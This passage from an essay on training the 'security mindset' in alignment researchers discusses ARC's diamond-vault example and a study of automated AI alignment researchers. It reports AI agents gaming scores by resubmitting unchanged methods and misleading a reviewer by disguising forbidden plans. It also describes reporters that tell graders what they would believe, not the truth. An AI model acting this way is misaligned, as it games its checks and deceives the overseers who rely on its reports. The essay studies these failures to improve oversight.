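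How close a 99 percent success rate is to a solution depends on how many systems people build and how bad one failure would be. If developers trained 50 systems this way and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be about 40 percent. Pope suggests training several models and having them check each other. This would help a lot if the models failed independently, but less if they shared a flaw, just as a single bug could reveal all seven hidden keys in Yudkowsky's password example.

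The best reply came from a commenter on Pope's post, who thought security differs from ordinary software engineering in whether the system is "thinking back". An AI is intelligent by design, so the possible opponent is inside the system. The commenter considered it a basic alignment skill to ask how a proposal would break, or what would happen if the AI thought about it. Pope answered that the laws governing training are not thinking back. The commenter agreed, but argued that researchers still need the security mindset when they choose what to train on and what to reward, because it is late to start once a misaligned AI exists.

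This leaves a fairly narrow disagreement about how many of the possible choices would produce a misaligned AI. If most would, researchers need to be suspicious from the start, but if few would, a good feel for how training behaves is worth more. Elspood (2022), who has more than twenty years' experience in computer security, favors suspicion and used to teach software developers that "security doesn't happen by accident."

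Pope also joked about a parenting book that would teach the security mindset to guarantee children's goals. The commenter, who lived with three small children, recommended looking into childproofing. Both have a point, since parents lock the medicine cupboard without treating the child as an enemy, but locking it doesn't teach the child good values.

Pope's objection is stronger against selecting for adversarial thinking than against selecting for the deep security mindset, because questioning your own assumptions is useful even when nobody is attacking, as the password accident at MIT showed. A selector who asks candidates to list attacks on an AI system could easily choose people who see malice everywhere and know little about training. It would be better to ask what a proposed training method assumes and which of those assumptions the evidence supports. Candidates would need to know some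 machine learning to answer well, and could lose marks for assuming an opponent where there is none.

### Proposing plans and breaking them

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) built this kind of criticism into its working method. ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) describes a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train an AI, and a breaker, who tries to construct a case in which the proposal fails.

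The problem in the report is how to get an AI to tell us what it knows. Suppose an AI guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what the camera will show. A thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The camera image still looks fine, but the AI may be able to tell that the diamond is gone.

The builder proposes training a second component, called a reporter, to answer questions about what the AI knows. People ask it whether the diamond is safe in cases where they know the answer, and the training rewards correct replies. The builder hopes the reporter will learn to translate the AI's knowledge into plain language.

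The breaker replies that the reporter could instead learn to work out what a person watching the camera would believe. This table compares the two kinds of reporter.

| What has happened | Reporter that says what the AI knows | Reporter that says what a viewer would believe |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place, camera working | Safe | Safe |
| Diamond stolen, camera working | Stolen | Stolen |
| Diamond stolen, photograph in front of camera | Stolen | Safe |

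Both reporters get full marks in the first two cases, so a million more examples like them wouldn't help. The third case would distinguish the reporters, but the people marking the answers see only the photograph, so they would mark the honest reporter wrong if they included this case in the training. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* gives a comic example of the same failure. Somebody asks a language model for a superintelligent insight, and the model works out what he is most likely to believe and replies that all problems are the fault of his outgroup.

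The builder might now hire experts who can detect a photograph. The breaker would answer that a cleverer thief could fool the experts too, and that the reporter could learn to predict what the experts believe. So hiring experts is only ordinary paranoia. A deeper solution would have to reward the honest reporter even when no human grader knows the truth.

The method in ARC's report is good practice for newcomers because it makes them write down exactly what a plan assumes. Some training programmes use similar exercises, in which newcomers propose alignment plans and others try to break them. One reader of the report thought most of its value came from watching the method in action. But this is another self-report, and the method trains people to notice flaws when prompted, since a breaker always knows the job is to find them. Yudkowsky wants people to look for flaws in their own plans instead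 of leaving that to others. A teacher could get a little closer to this by having students submit a plan without mentioning a breaker, then counting how many of the flaws that others find were already pointed out in the student's plan.

A breaker can also win without showing that the failure is likely. ARC describes its aim as solving alignment in the worst case, so one coherent story of failure is enough to make the builder revise the proposal. This rule is sensible for research that aims at certainty. However, a student who learned only this game might treat every imaginable failure as equally important, and Felten's reply about SmartWater shows why that is a mistake.

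### What the training programmes measure

Conjecture, an AI company in London, tried to produce unusual researchers in 2022 with an incubator called Refine. Adam Shimi, who ran it, wanted a handful of participants to develop their own alignment ideas, different from those the field was already pursuing. After the first cohort, he wrote in a retrospective that the company had no plans for another, partly because running the programme well would take too much of its time. With so few participants and no comparison group, we can't tell from Refine whether the ability is unteachable or a few months was too short to teach it.

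Two larger programmes put more weight on skills that are easier to check. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a several-week course in which participants build neural networks, examine how they work inside, and learn to evaluate language models. Applicants need to be good at programming and mathematics. MATS pairs each participant with an experienced researcher for a few months of supervised research. Mentors have a large say in whom they take, and some ask applicants to do a piece of research as a work sample.

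The two programmes mainly report participants' satisfaction and confidence, the research they produce, and the jobs they get. None of this measures whether participants have become better at noticing, unprompted, that a plan would fail. Job outcomes are useful if the aim is a larger field. But applicants good enough to be admitted might have found similar jobs anyway, and Yudkowsky's complaint is that the field employs people who lack this skill.

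It wouldn't be hard to collect better evidence. Popular programmes turn away many applicants who are nearly as good as those they accept. An organiser with 20 places left and 40 candidates of about the same quality could fill the places by lottery. A year later, all 40 would do a paid research job that seemed to be about something else, such as summarising a training plan for a busy manager. The plan would contain a serious flaw, and the organisers would count how many people in each group mentioned it. This would measure the gain from training, which is missing from any comparison between training people and selecting them. With only 20 people in each group, though, a small difference would be hard to distinguish from chance.

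### Why mistakes are hard to confirm

Everyone would need to agree that the flaw in that experiment was a flaw, and alignment has few flaws like that. A student in a capture-the-flag contest knows within minutes whether her attack has worked, so she can try ten ideas in an afternoon and learn from each. Pope argues that breaking things is a good way to find experts in computer security because it's easy to check whether an attack has worked, and that alignment mostly lacks such easy checks.

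One of his examples is a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard to train machines to recognise happiness in human faces and voices, then use that happiness as the reward for more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Pope doubts that Hibbard's plan would work, but he doesn't think the objection shows that it would fail, because it depends on untested beliefs about how powerful AI systems would think. The two men would therefore give different marks to a student who raised this objection in an exam.

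Even when somebody runs an experiment, the result can be hard to interpret. Pope describes an argument about "optimization demons", which are self-reinforcing patterns that could exploit flaws in a training process and take it over. One researcher built an example in which gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, produced such a pattern, but the example had only 16 dimensions and looked nothing like ordinary training. Roughly two and a half years later, somebody else increased the number of dimensions to 1,000 and got very different results. The new version was still far smaller than any realistic system, and people continued to disagree about what it meant. Learners won't improve much through practice when feedback is this infrequent and ambiguous.

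Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute generalise the point in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can reliably agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they can't. Writing the code for an experiment is crisp, while deciding what the experiment implies about a future AI is fuzzy, and people's judgement of such questions may be systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and experiments eventually corrected them. But researchers can't safely find out whether a very powerful AI is misaligned by releasing it and watching, so they might not discover an alignment mistake until it was too late to correct.

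Some mistakes come to light earlier. After its models were involved in cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that its pre-release auditing had not led it to expect misalignment that severe. A teacher could turn cases like this into exercises by giving students the information the auditors had beforehand and asking them what they would have tested.

The lack of feedback also makes it easy to mistake fluent pessimism for insight. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the case for doom in a recent book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rests on vague theoretical arguments, parables and analogies. A selector who agreed with the book might see the same arguments as a sign of the security mindset. A programme could then choose and reward people for sharing its teachers' opinions without the teachers or students finding out.

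Teachers can avoid some of this by choosing alignment problems that have clear answers. For example, students can tell whether a prompt gets past a chatbot's safeguards as easily as they can tell whether an exploit works. But they might improve only at the problems that teachers can mark. Yudkowsky's warning about geniuses from fields with quick feedback also applies to students trained on quick feedback. The case for training alignment researchers this way depends heavily on whether skill at problems with clear answers transfers to problems without them, and nobody has tested this.

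### When AI systems do the research

The shortage of talented people would matter less if AI systems could do the research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this on ten known problems, including deception, flattering users and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Their study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme in August 2026.

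For each problem, five agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a way to retrain a small AI model, and wrote a short paper describing the method before seeing any results. If a monitoring program approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour, saw the model's scores on several public tests, and tried again. The agents could read one another's results. They never saw the test questions, and one further test for each problem stayed hidden from them completely.

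The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten problems. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. On all seven, the best automated method beat the best human idea, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960 at the study's rate of $4 an hour each, excluding the computers that do the training, while one person's eight hours cost $1,200.

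The comparison put the humans at a disadvantage because, unlike the agents, they couldn't see their scores and try again. The scoring made this worse, because a method's score was the geometric mean of its improvements on the different tests, which is zero if any one of them fails to improve. An agent that got a zero could see which test was responsible and fix the problem. Suppose a person's idea closes 60 percent of the gap to a perfect score on one test, 50 percent on a second and nothing on a third. It scores zero, while a method that closes 30 percent on all three scores 30, although its average improvement is smaller.

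The automated score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck raised it. If 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. That much luck couldn't explain the largest differences. On deception, Anthropic reports that automated researchers closed 85 percent of the gap on average, compared with 20 percent for the methods of six human researchers. But that compares the winners of long searches with the average person's only attempt. Anthropic also says Claude's best method on deception performed 20 percent better than the best human proposal, a much smaller lead.

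Chen and colleagues started 30 automated runs from a human idea and let the system choose the direction of another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so for these problems the study detected no benefit from an experienced person's suggestion of where to start. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the 28 researchers may not have been the strongest in the field.

All of this happened after people had noticed the problems and built tests for them. Chen and colleagues list unknown or rare failures as a weakness of the approach, because an automated researcher has nothing to improve when no test exists. The study doesn't measure, in humans or machines, the ability Yudkowsky considers scarce, which is noticing a fatal difficulty that nobody has pointed out. It suggests that people who can devise fixes for known failures may soon be less scarce, in which case people who can tell what the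 tests are missing would become a larger part of the shortage.

A second monitor found that the agents had cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but eight had tried to mislead the reviewer, in some cases by disguising a plan that the rules forbade. None of the methods reported in the study came from cheating. Pope's argument that alignment research usually has no adversary looking for holes in it applies less when the researchers are AI systems with a score to maximise. Whoever designs the rules for such systems would benefit from some ordinary paranoia.

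Bowkis and colleagues expect this checking to get harder. Training an AI on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they don't. AI systems also make mistakes that wouldn't occur to a person. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under examination that it is being tested. Hundreds of experiments run by copies of the same model may also share one wrong assumption, so their agreement is weak evidence. A reviewer has to ask what the whole body of evidence depends on, which is close to the deep security mindset.

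Automated research could also help train such reviewers, because it produces a large supply of plans with known results. Students could read the short papers that the agents wrote before their experiments and predict which methods would damage the model's other abilities or fail one of the tests. They could do twenty in a day and learn each answer immediately, which no alignment teacher could have offered before. However, they would still be spotting known kinds of failure after being prompted to look for them.

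To find out whether human talent remains the limit, researchers could ask people to break the winning methods instead of proposing their own. A group of security professionals, a group of alignment researchers without security experience, and a group of automated auditors would each have a week to find situations in which the retrained models still misbehaved. The organisers would check each claimed failure by running the situation on the models. If the security professionals found serious failures that the other two groups missed, that would be a good reason to recruit more people like them.
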